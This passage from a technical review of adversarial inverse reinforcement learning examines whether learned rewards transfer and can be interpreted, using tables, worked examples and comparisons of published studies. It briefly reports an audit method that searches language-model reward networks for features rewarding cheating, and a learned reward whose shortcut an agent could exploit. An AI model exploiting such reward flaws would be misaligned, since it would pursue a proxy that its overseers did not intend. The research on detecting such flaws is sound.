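Fu and colleagues published three such tests in 2018. One used the small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 everywhere else, so it depended only on the state. The state-only g matched the true reward up to a constant, while a g that could also depend on the action was a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a policy for each reward. The policy for the state-only reward performed as well as the one for the true reward, while the policy for the state-action reward did barely better than random actions.

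The theory predicts this, because an agent trained on log π keeps the demonstrator's old action frequencies, and in a redrawn world the actions that used to lead to the rewarded state are, on average, no better than any others.

The other two tests used simulated bodies. In the maze test, a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal, and the way round is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the ant test, a four-legged body learns to run forwards, then its two front legs shrink and stop working. GAIL doesn't produce a reward that a new agent could use, so Fu and colleagues tested its trained policy in the changed environment without retraining it. Each score is a mean over five runs.

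| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator over whole trajectories, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Discriminator over whole trajectories, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action g | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only g | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the agent trained on state-only AIRL's reward performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The state-action rewards and GAIL's old policy sent the agent along its old path, which the wall now blocked. The state-only reward from the trajectory method also failed, and Fu and colleagues report that this method learns poorly even in the original task. The original ant ran sideways, but the disabled ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its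 hind legs, which it could not have learned by copying the old gait.

Still, the agent trained on g scored only 41% as much as the agent trained on the true reward (130.3 against 315.5). Both agents had the same kind of optimiser, so much of the gap probably comes from errors in g, though with only five runs and no measure of spread, some of it could be due to chance. The two tasks also have very simple aims, reaching a place and moving forwards. The ant runs on a straight course, where rewarding position leads to the same behaviour as rewarding speed.

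### What made the difference?

Unlike the trajectory method, state-only AIRL evaluates single steps, has a separate potential, and uses a linear g instead of a two-layer network. Because the two methods differ in several ways, comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative. Fu and colleagues list a linear g for AIRL without distinguishing the versions, so the main difference between them is whether g receives the action. Removing the action raised the maze score from −31.2 to −8.82. The linear g that received the action did not transfer, so a small g is not enough for transfer by itself.

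The scores do not show how much the potential contributed, because the comparison does not include state-only AIRL without a potential. The two-state world gives some idea of what would happen without it. Suppose the score is g(s) alone and training continues until neither the policy nor the discriminator changes. The policy then heads for B 54% of the time instead of 62%, and g puts B only 0.33 above A instead of 1. But the reward is still higher at B, so an agent trained on it would still head for B after the two actions swap effects. In this example, restricting the reward to states is enough to rank the two states correctly in the new world, but the potential is needed to get the size of the difference right.

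It is also unclear how much the linear g contributed. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) trained state-only AIRL with three hidden layers in both g and h, and the learned rewards transferred badly. But they also used different bodies, different changes to the environment and a different kind of demonstrator, so the size of g may not explain the poor transfer.

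### Moving the policy instead of the reward

A policy can score well on a damaged ant even if the learned reward is poor. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to options, which are sub-policies that each run for several steps, such as walking to a gap in a wall. Each option has its own state-only reward term. Splitting a task into reusable parts is meant to make it transfer better than a single policy would.

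The tests run the trained policy in the new environment without retraining, so they measure how well the policy performs there and provide little evidence about the reward. The table gives the mean reward over 100 runs for two altered ants.

| Method | All legs twice as long | One leg shortened |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −11.6 | 134.3 |
| Two options | 4.7 | 122.6 |
| Four options | −1.7 | 167.1 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 142.9 | 335.4 |

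When the ant had one leg shortened, using two options did worse than AIRL and using four did better. When the ant had longer legs, every policy did badly. Options helped more in tasks with several stages. When the long-legged ant had to push a block aside to reach a goal, AIRL scored 0.02, using four options scored 0.55, and the true reward scored 0.90.

AIRL's policy scored 134.3 on the ant with the shortened leg, about the same as the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues got after training a new agent on g. The comparison is loose because their ant lost two legs, which is a harder test than losing one. But a transfer score is more informative alongside the old policy's score in the same environment, which Fu and colleagues reported only for GAIL.

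Options would also create a new problem for anyone who reused the rewards. *oIRL* proves that each option's reward term equals the true reward plus a constant, but the constants can differ between options. If one option's constant is higher by 1, an agent retrained on these rewards gains an extra 1 for every step it spends in that option, whether or not the option is useful in the new environment.

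### A retest in the same maze

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) repeats the maze test with nine random seeds and adds two other ways of learning a reward. One fits a network to the true reward's values, and the other learns from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The scores are for agents trained from scratch on each reward.

| Reward | Training maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
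| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to the true values | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The state-only reward failed in the training maze too, so the moved wall cannot be the cause. Yet the policy AIRL had trained alongside this reward scored −5.43 in the training maze, almost as well as the agent trained on the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests that the learned reward is reasonable for the steps this policy takes, but not for the different steps a new agent takes while learning.

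The same paper introduces a distance between rewards, called EPIC. To compute it, one puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping, then measures how well they correlate over a sample of steps. The result does not depend on the rewards' scale either. Converted back to correlations, the distances for state-only AIRL give 0.35 to 0.67, depending on the sample of steps, while the reward fitted to the true values has a correlation above 0.99. State-action AIRL correlates negatively with the true reward in every sample. Since shaping has no effect on this measure, leftover shaping cannot explain the poor match. Comparing the true reward with g or with the whole score f gives the same result, because g and f differ only by a shaping term.

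The retest shows that AIRL does not automatically do well in this maze, but it does not show that the 2018 result was a mistake. The set-ups were not identical, since an agent trained on the true reward scored −6.59 in the changed maze in the retest and −8.45 in the original test. Fu and colleagues had also chosen their settings by a grid search.

A reward can fail in this way even if it is wrong in only a few places. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also includes a hand-built reward that equals the true one except near a single spot away from the best route to the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The two rewards are nearly identical on the expert's steps because the expert rarely goes near that spot. A new agent trained on the hand-built reward scored −30.4 in the training maze, as badly as one trained on the reward from state-action AIRL.

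### Rewards that forget

Luo and colleagues argue that a reward learned through adversarial training depends on the policy as well as on the dynamics. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. As the policy improves, the discriminator gets worse at recognising unskilled behaviour, so the reward is less useful for training a new agent, which starts out unskilled.

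They tested this with GAIL on Half-Cheetah. They saved the discriminator every five rounds, separately trained a policy on the true reward, and kept data from every stage of that policy's training. Early GAIL discriminators could tell poor running from the expert's, but late ones could not and gave poor running a higher reward than good running. GAIL has no reward term of its own, so this is only indirect evidence about g. But AIRL trains its discriminator in the same alternating way, which is why Fu and colleagues also trained it on steps from the previous 20 rounds.

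Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that uses neither g nor h, and its reward can depend on the action. They save a discriminator every five rounds for 500 rounds and average the rewards from all of them, instead of keeping only the last one. To reduce the dependence on the dynamics, they pass the state and the action through separate encoders and penalise the encodings for containing information about the next state.

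For the transfer test, they varied gravity between 5.3 and 18 m/s² (about 9.8 on Earth) and trained new agents on each learned reward. After each update to an agent's policy, they checked whether its learned and true rewards had both risen or both fallen. The table gives the share of updates where this happened. "GAIL with memory" trains its discriminator on steps from all earlier policies.

| Task | Discriminator ensemble | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL | GAIL with memory |
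|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Guessing would give about 0.5. State-only AIRL is not much above that on three bodies and is well below it on Half-Cheetah. The policies that AIRL trained alongside these rewards mostly imitated the expert well. On Half-Cheetah, for example, the policy scored 4,245 in the original environment, compared with the expert's 3,930. As in the maze, AIRL produced a good policy but a reward that can't train a new one. A memory of earlier policies improved GAIL's results on three of the four bodies, which supports the argument about forgetting, but worsened them on Half-Cheetah.

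The comparison puts AIRL at a disadvantage because its theory assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, whose choices vary, whereas the demonstrator in these tests always takes the same action in the same state. Without that variation, the log-probabilities that f is supposed to match are not finite, and the demonstrations do not show how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another.

The ensemble's penalty, which removes information about the next state, can also remove information about the reward. A runner's speed, for instance, determines the reward but also predicts where the runner will be next. The penalty therefore needs careful tuning, and the weights that Luo and colleagues used range from 0.0003 on Hopper and Walker2d to 1 on Ant. Someone who doesn't know the true reward has no obvious way to choose the weight. On Half-Cheetah, a new agent could learn from an ensemble without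 the penalty in the original environment, but it learned nothing under changed gravity. When Luo and colleagues also changed the damping of the joints, the ensemble's reward did much worse on Ant than transferring GAIL's old policy directly.

### When training does not settle

AIRL's guarantee applies at the point where neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches that point. The two-state world shows one way training can fail. Suppose each round first trains the discriminator to its optimum against the current policy, then trains the policy to its optimum for the new score. The optimal discriminator's score depends partly on how often the current policy visits each state. If the policy visits B too rarely, the score overstates B's reward, and the next policy visits B too often.

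The size of these swings depends on the discount factor, γ. Each round multiplies the error in the policy's log-odds by −γ, so the error changes sign and shrinks. With γ = 0.5, the chance of heading for B starts at 50%, moves to 68%, 59% and 64%, and soon settles at the correct 62%. With γ = 0.99, a more common value, the error shrinks by only 1% per round. The true difference in reward between B and A is 1, but the difference in g is 1.99 in the first round, 0.02 in the second and 1.97 in the third. After 100 rounds, it still swings between about 0.6 and 1.4.

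Smaller steps damp the swings. If the policy's log-odds move only halfway to their new optimum in each round, nearly all of the error disappears after one round, even with γ = 0.99. The optimiser that Fu and colleagues used may help in this way, because it limits how far the policy can move in one update. In a real task, the errors in many states interact, and nobody can work out the right step size in advance.

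### Changing the policy optimiser

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the policy in AIRL's loop. Zhang and colleagues compared two common ones and found that the choice affects the learned reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from steps the current policy has just taken. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores and reuses old steps, so it needs fewer new ones, and it adds its own entropy bonus. With SAC, AIRL imitated demonstrators faster and better than with PPO on four simulated bodies, and came close to the expert's level. But the rewards it learned with SAC transferred poorly.

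Their remedy is to use PPO while learning the reward, and SAC afterwards to train the new agent on it. They tried this on five transfers:

- from the original maze to its mirror image
- from the original maze to one with several walls
- from a maze with two walls to the one with several
- from the ant to one with disabled legs
- from the ant to one with legs twice as long

With five seeds each, the combination came close to an agent trained on the true reward in all five. Zhang and colleagues also took the reward from six points late in its training and trained a good agent with each version, so the results do not depend on a lucky choice of stopping point.

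These results are far better than those of the retest, in the same family of mazes. They also show that a poor transfer score can result from how the new agent was trained. When Zhang and colleagues used PPO both to learn the reward and to train the new agent, the agent did well in the mirrored maze but clearly worse than one trained with SAC on the other transfers. They reasonably object to earlier studies that judged AIRL's transfer using SAC to learn the reward or PPO to train the new agent.

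Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They prove that a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term, the average log-probability of the next action, which depends on the old dynamics. The proof assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward without an entropy bonus. If such a demonstrator has a single best action in each state, it takes that action with probability 1, so the log-probability is zero and the extra term vanishes. If the demonstrator is instead soft-optimal with the same entropy weight as the learner, the term appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

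In their later paper, which also contains the argument about random matrices, Zhang and colleagues blame noise. An algorithm that learns from data collected under an older policy can correct for the mismatch by weighting each step by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but these ratios make the updates more variable. Standard SAC doesn't use such ratios, however, because it samples the next action from the current policy.

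Entropy could also do harm by being counted twice. The policy's reward in AIRL, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, and SAC adds a second one. In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, if the second bonus has a weight of 1, training settles where the policy heads for B 57% of the time and g is 1.2 higher at B than at A. With a weight of 0.2, the difference is 1.06. Errors of this size would hardly ruin a transfer, so double counting is probably at most part of the explanation. The version with SAC also updates the policy several times per discriminator update, which could worsen swings like those described above.

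An optimiser that reuses old data without an entropy bonus would help separate these possibilities. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation, so it could not settle the question. Whatever the cause, SAC produced better policies but worse rewards, which contradicts the paper's earlier claim that a good policy guarantees a good reward.

### Episodes that end early

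Many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal or falls over, after which it collects no more reward. The agent therefore gains from prolonging the episode if its rewards are positive and from ending it quickly if they are negative, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted.

The form of the reward can determine whether it works in a changed environment, before any learning takes place. For GAIL, Luo and colleagues use −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Suppose γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent that imitates the demonstrator perfectly has D = 0.5 and earns 0.69 per step, for a discounted total of 6.6 if it reaches the goal in ten steps. An agent that wanders forever with D at only 0.1 earns 0.105 per step, but its discounted total is 10.5, which is more than the agent that reaches the goal receives.

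AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, can be positive or negative, so it has no fixed bonus for survival. It tends to be negative while the policy is still learning. Once f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities, the average reward is below zero for any policy that doesn't match the demonstrator. For the coin-tossing policy in the two-state world, it is about −0.03 per step. Ending the episode would stop these negative rewards, but if the demonstrator rarely takes the action that ends it, that action's low score discourages the policy from taking it.

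A new agent trained on g has no log π in its reward, but the reward still includes g's unknown constant. This constant can make the agent avoid an exit, as in the earlier example, or seek one. Suppose a walking body's episode ends when it falls, and g is so low that each step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, walking forever has a return of −100 and falling after one step has a return of −1, so the agent learns to fall. If g is too high, the agent learns to stay upright, which looks like success even if g contains nothing useful about how to walk.

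Demonstrations by skilled agents help little with this, because they may contain no falls. The eight demonstrations that Luo and colleagues used for each body average 1,000 steps, the usual time limit in these tasks, so the demonstrators evidently never fell. On Hopper and Walker2d, where episodes normally end when the body falls, a transfer score therefore depends partly on whether g's overall level happens to favour survival. Half-Cheetah episodes normally run to the time limit whatever the body does, so g's overall level cannot explain why state-only AIRL agreed with the true reward on only 29% of updates in that task.

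## Does the separation make a learned reward easier to interpret?

A transfer test needs a true reward to score against. Someone who learns a reward from a real demonstrator doesn't have one, so they may want to inspect the learned reward before training a robot on it. A reward is interpretable in this sense if a person inspecting it can predict which outcomes it favours and spot where it departs from the intended goal.

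The recovery theorem concerns only how g relates to the true reward r, while interpretability depends on whether a reader can understand g. A g that equals r up to a constant may still be hard to understand if it is a neural network with a million weights, and a short formula that is easy to understand may be badly wrong.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a reason to expect rewards to be easier to interpret than policies. In an example they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect policies to become more complicated as agents improve, while people's goals stay about as complex as they are now. Their argument applies only to a reward that encodes the goal without the actions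 used to reach it, so it doesn't apply to log π, which encodes only the policy's choice of actions.

### What the separation makes visible

In the two-state world, log π lists the button the demonstrator prefers in each state, "switch" in A and "stay" in B. The reward term g has only two numbers, and B's is 1 higher than A's. A reader can tell directly from g that the demonstrator would still head for B if the buttons swapped effects. A reader of log π would first have to notice that both preferred buttons led to B before the swap.

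For predicting the demonstrator's next action in a familiar environment, log π is more convenient than g. The exponential of −0.474 is 0.62, the probability that the demonstrator presses that button, whereas getting this probability from g requires solving the soft Bellman equations. The separation is more useful for understanding what the demonstrator is trying to achieve.

Even a correct g is easy to misread, because only differences in g are meaningful. Values of −0.974 for A and 0.026 for B fit the demonstrations as well as 0 and 1 do, but a reader might conclude from the negative value that the demonstrator finds A unpleasant. Fu and colleagues avoid this in their drawings of the small random worlds by shifting all the rewards to the same average.

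Fu and colleagues also mapped the reward that AIRL learned in the maze, and remark that it contains little shaping. If the training maze's value function had shaped the reward, the wall would be visible on the map, because two spots on either side of a wall are close together but can be very different distances from the goal by the routes open to the agent. The wall's absence from the map is weaker evidence than it seems if the map shows the linear g that Fu and colleagues list for AIRL. A linear g is a weighted sum of the point's coordinates, which can only slope evenly in one direction, so it couldn't have shown a detour round the wall however it was trained.

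### Simplifying a reward after training

Another approach is to learn any reward that fits the demonstrations and then make it easier to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, start from a learned reward r and search for a potential Φ that makes the shaped version, r', as easy to read as possible. They represent Φ by a table or a small neural network and adjust it by gradient descent on a loss function. The method needs only the values of r, so it works on a reward from any source.

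No formula captures readability, so Jenner and Gleave try two cost functions, each based on one way a reward can be easy to read. The sparsity cost is the average of |r'| over a sample of steps. It favours rewards that are zero nearly everywhere, which leave few steps to look at. The smoothness cost is the average change in r' from one step to the next. It favours rewards that a reader can follow as a trend. Jenner and Gleave also try versions with log(1 + |x|) in place of |x|, which give similar results.

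They first tested the method on rewards they had shaped themselves, in a 10-by-10 grid. One reward was 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a diagonal path to the goal. They added three kinds of shaping to each, one of them random. Both cost functions recovered something close to the original reward.

The original rewards in this test were simple, but the simplest equivalent reward is not always the true one. The two-state world is a counterexample, and the table shows the reward that minimises the sparsity cost in that world, with all four steps weighted equally.

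| Step | True reward | Sparsest equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| "stay" in A | 0 | −0.33 |
| "switch" in A, to B | 0 | 0 |
| "stay" in B | 1 | 0.33 |
| "switch" in B, to A | 1 | 0 |

The absolute values add up to 2 for the true reward and 0.67 for the sparsest one. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in every environment. But someone reading the sparsest reward would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes remaining in A, likes remaining in B and is indifferent to moving, when it actually likes being in B, whatever it does there.

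The search would have found the true reward, up to a constant, if it had penalised differences between the rewards of the two actions in a state. This penalty forces the potential to be equal in A and B. AIRL's state-only g applies the same preference during training. It also amounts to searching equivalent rewards for a simple one, meaning one that ignores the action and the next state. The theorem justifies this preference when the true reward has that form, but a preference for sparse or smooth rewards has no such justification.

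Jenner and Gleave then learned rewards from data in the same grids, using AIRL on an expert's demonstrations and a second method on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The rewards from comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, though the goal was often somewhat easier to see. AIRL's rewards differed even more from the true ones, and no potential could make them match. Jenner and Gleave infer that neither method had learned a validly shaped version of the true reward. The main obstacle to interpreting these rewards was therefore error, which separating reward from shaping doesn't remove.

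Preprocessing can at least make errors in a learned reward easier to see. In mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. Preprocessing made the rewards learned from comparisons much simpler, especially when the comparisons came from a shaped reward, but some noise remained. The same procedure produced clean curves from shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real mistakes in the learned reward.

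They also caution that one of two equivalent rewards may be much harder to learn from, so an agent trained on the original reward may not do what someone reading the simplified version would expect.

### Comparing rewards without their shaping

The EPIC distance, familiar from the retest of the maze, removes shaping without searching for the best potential. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives a fixed formula, called canonicalisation, that turns all shaped versions of a reward into the same function:

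C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + E[γr(s',A,S') − r(s,A,S') − γr(S,A,S')].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. Suppose someone shapes r with a potential that is 1 higher in the current state s. The first term falls by 1, but so does r(s,A,S'), which the formula subtracts, so the changes cancel. If the potential is 1 higher in the next state s', the first term rises by γ and the second falls by γ, which also cancel. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of steps and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

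With states and actions drawn evenly, the canonical form of the true reward in the two-state world is 0.25 for arriving in B and −0.25 for arriving in A. Log π, written as a function of the state reached, has the same canonical form, so the distance between the two is 0, as it should be.

Log π as a function of state and action is the entangled version, and its distance from the true reward depends on the sample of steps. Its canonical form is 0.25 for "switch" in A and "stay" in B, and −0.25 for the other two. In the original world, the first two lead to B, so the distance is again 0. On steps from the rewired world, they lead to A, and the distance is 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* therefore recommends a broad sample of plausible steps. Its bound on how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward holds only if the sample covers the steps that agents will take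 in the new environment.

A broad sample is also a problem because it includes steps unlike those in the training data, where a learned reward's values are unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection to the canonicalisation itself, which pairs states with next states at random and so evaluates the reward on such steps.

*STARC* (2023) also proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns in a given environment. For example, suppose an action leads to x or z with equal probability. If we add 100 for landing in x and −100 for landing in z to each of two opposite rewards, the additions average to zero, so the two rewards still favour opposite behaviour in that environment. But the large shared part dominates the correlation,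 so the distance is close to 0.

For someone with only demonstrations, the biggest limitation of EPIC is that it needs a second reward to compare with. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests comparing rewards from several methods or datasets and trusting the largest cluster, since many methods are less likely to all make the same mistake. A person could then study one reward in the cluster closely and apply some of the conclusions to the others. But agreement is poor evidence about anything the demonstrations leave open, because methods that share an assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state, will agree there whether or not the assumption is true.

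### What a tidy reward term can hide

A linear g is a short list of weights whether training succeeds or fails. In the retest of the maze, checking only AIRL's own policy would have given no reason to doubt the reward, but the reward failed when a new agent trained on it.

The runner on a straight track shows that reading g can mislead even when training succeeds. "Wants to go fast" and "wants to be far along the track" are both plausible motives, and if g expresses one, a reader can't tell from g that the other fits equally well.

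Sometimes the demonstrations can reveal an error in g, but only if somebody compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the behaviour that g predicts. In the example where pressing "switch" takes effort, the best state-only reward exaggerates the preference for B, but the exaggerated number looks as reasonable as the correct one.

The potential h can also be misread, since a high h doesn't mean that the demonstrator wanted to be in that state for its own sake. At best, h is the soft value function, which estimates how good it was to be in each state in the training environment. A doorway can have a high h because the goal is behind it, and that value is no longer correct if the door is blocked.

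Soft values also include the entropy bonus, which rewards having options. Suppose one room has ten doors, another has two, and all the doors lead to the same corridor. The soft value of the first room is higher by log(10/2), or about 1.6, even if the rooms give the same reward. In the two-state world, the rewards of A and B would have to differ by 1.6 to produce the same gap in h. If g is wrong because some states are not linked, as on the checkerboard, h is also wrong and isn't a good estimate of value.

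### Rewards computed from images

A reward network that takes in pixels can still be hard to interpret after its shaping is removed. Michaud and colleagues trained such networks directly on the true reward's values, so shaping was not the problem. In one task, an agent in a small grid earned 1 for reaching a goal block, which was in one of two corners. They used a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and found that the network's output depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Calculating the true reward also requires the image before the move, because the agent covers the block when it arrives.

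Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this with made-up images. When they deleted the block, the output was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they put blocks in both corners, the output was close to 0, even when the agent had just reached one of them. The shortcut is harmless in the original task, and agents trained on the network's output also did well in a version with two goals. But the shortcut would fail badly if the world contained an object that removed the goals, because an agent could then collect reward by removing them.

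The made-up images confirmed a fault that a saliency map had only suggested. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that the explanations are often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps only to generate hypotheses. Michaud and colleagues add that such tools treat every change in the output as important, including changes that don't affect behaviour, such as those from shaping, and warn that the tools can give a false sense of security. Removing shaping first might reduce these false alarms, but they didn't try it.

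A more direct solution is to learn the reward in a readable form. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, learn decision trees from comparisons between trajectories. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart leave a stretch of track. Plots of the learned tree's three decision points showed that it rewarded an upright pole but set no limit on the cart's position. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart reached the end of the stretch.

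Agents trained on this reward did well from the usual start, scoring 191 to 200 out of 200. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted stretch, they scored about 8, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because the fault doesn't show in ordinary performance. They could see it in the tree before training any agent. A transfer test would also have found it, but only if the test changed the starting position.

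Kalra and Brown's trees became harder to read as they grew deeper. In Atari games, agents trained with the trees generally did worse than agents trained with a neural network, and Kalra and Brown suspect that rewards simple enough to trace are too sparse to learn from. They describe a tension between using shaped rewards to make training easier and unshaped ones to make the reward easier to read. AIRL's split could ease this tension, because g and the whole score f differ only by shaping. A person could read g while the agent trains on f, although in a changed environment the old potential might misdirect the agent's early learning.

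*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program and improves the program by evolutionary search until it fits an expert's trajectories. People can inspect and run the program. But a one-line program that returns a runner's speed is as easy to read as one that returns a multiple of its position, so readability doesn't show which reward is right.

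### Tests with people

Nobody appears to have tested whether people understand g better than a reward that still contains shaping. Fu and colleagues interpreted the maps themselves, as Jenner and Gleave did with the plots.

The nearest evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which tested how well people understood rewards under several kinds of explanation. Showing them the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity. People understood rewards with more features less well and with more mental effort, and summarising the features in broader terms helped when the reward was complex. This gives some support to the separation, since a g with one number per state is shorter than a reward with one number per state and action. But the rewards in the study were weighted sums of features, which are much easier to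 show than a network.

Experts can struggle to interpret even hand-written rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simple task. The practitioners sometimes also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of trajectories agreed with a person's ranking. When they saw the score, they picked rewards that trained good agents 41% more often than when they could only read the functions. Shaping doesn't affect this score for trajectories that start the same way, so people can use it to check a learned reward without separating out the shaping, if someone is available to rank trajectories.

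Two studies tested explanations of what a robot has failed to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm named the feature that its learned reward got wrong and then asked for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people received a similar explanation before choosing between trajectories. Both studies measured how good the reward was after people responded, which shows whether an explanation improves teaching but not whether people could have interpreted the reward without help.

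Auditors have also started to apply IRL to language models. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a model learned from training on human feedback as a separate reward network, then searches that network for features that reward cheating. It contrasts this network with the reward implied by direct preference optimisation, a training method, which is hard to decompose because it depends on the model's own log-probabilities. This is similar to the complaint about log π, but a separate network may still contain shaping.

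*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) comes closest to testing AIRL itself. The study used AIRL to learn a reward for a grid world in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. Each explanation showed two short paths from the same starting point, with the average reward for each, so that a reader could work out why the rewards differed. The study used a neural network in place of a reader. After training on 800 of these pairs, the network's predictions for new paths had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned reward. Wehner and colleagues note that the learned reward was noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

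Wehner and colleagues' reward depended on the action as well as the state, so it was not guaranteed to be free of shaping. Leftover shaping would affect explanations of this kind, because two paths that start in the same state but end in different ones differ in potential as well as in true reward. They did not repeat the test with a state-only g, and they leave a study with human readers to future work.

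## What further information would pin the reward down?

A soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour leaves the value of each state undetermined. AIRL fixes these values by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, so it recovers the wrong reward when the demonstrator also cares about actions. Other methods let the reward depend on the action and use either outside information or demonstrations from a second environment. In the table, an environment means the dynamics together with the discount factor.

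| What the observer assumes or knows | What the demonstrations then determine | Can the demonstrations contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | The reward of every state, up to a constant, if the dynamics give the demonstrator enough control | Yes |
| The reward of one action in every state | The reward of every other action | No |
| The average reward of the actions in every state | The reward of every action | No |
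| The demonstrator has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments | The reward of every action, up to a constant | Yes |

When the demonstrations can't contradict an assumption, a false one still produces a reward that fits them perfectly.

### A known reward for one action

Economists usually fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's proof that this is enough. Write a₀ for the anchor and suppose its reward is zero everywhere. An observer who knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the demonstrator's policy can then find the reward in three steps:

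1. Compare each action with the anchor. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the difference between two log-probabilities in a state equals the difference between the two Qs.
2. Find V from the anchor alone. Its Q is γE[V(s')|s,a₀] because it earns nothing now, and also V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Equating the two gives V(s) = γE[V(s')|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s). Only V is unknown, and since γ is below 1 there is exactly one solution.
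3. Work back to the reward. V gives the anchor's Q, the first step gives every other Q, and r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')|s,a].

If the anchor's reward is some other known number, the observer adds it to the right-hand side in the second step.

No state-only reward can fit the version of the two-state world in which pressing "switch" lowers the demonstrator's reward by 0.5. An observer can recover this penalty in both directions if they know one reward per state, here that "stay" earns 0 in A and 1 in B. The log-probabilities of "stay" are −0.728 in A and −0.295 in B. The second step gives V(A) = 0.5V(A) + 0.728, so V(A) is 1.456, and V(B) = 1 + 0.5V(B) + 0.295, so V(B) is 2.59. In A, the log-probability of "switch" is −0.660, so its Q is 0.796. Subtracting half of V(B) leaves a reward of −0.5. The same calculation in B gives 0.5, which is 0.5 less than staying there earns.

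Now suppose switching is free again, and the observer makes the seemingly harmless assumption that "stay" earns nothing in either state. The observer then infers V(A) = 1.948 and V(B) = 0.948, with a reward of 1 for switching out of A and −1 for switching out of B. This is the earlier reward with the values of A and B exchanged, lowered by 0.5 throughout. It fits the demonstrations exactly but leads a new agent mostly to A once the buttons swap effects.

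Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it can accommodate any behaviour. That is true when fitting the demonstrations, but if the reward will be used in a changed environment, the anchor's assumed reward must also be correct up to a constant. If "stay" earned 5 in both states and the observer assumed 0, every inferred reward would be 5 too low, which wouldn't change the best behaviour unless the task can end early.

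Kang's example of an anchor is engine replacement in John Rust's 1987 model of a bus company, where the known reward is the cost of a new engine. This is plausible because a new engine costs about the same however worn the old one is. Similarly, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it, whatever the conditions there.

"Do nothing" is a riskier anchor in medicine. If a doctor's reward includes how ill the patient is, then giving no treatment has a lower reward with a dying patient than with a healthy one. Setting both rewards to zero transfers that difference to the rewards of the treatments. A walking robot has no obvious anchor, since switching off the motors has a different effect when it is standing than when it is in mid-stride.

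### Known averages and recorded outcomes

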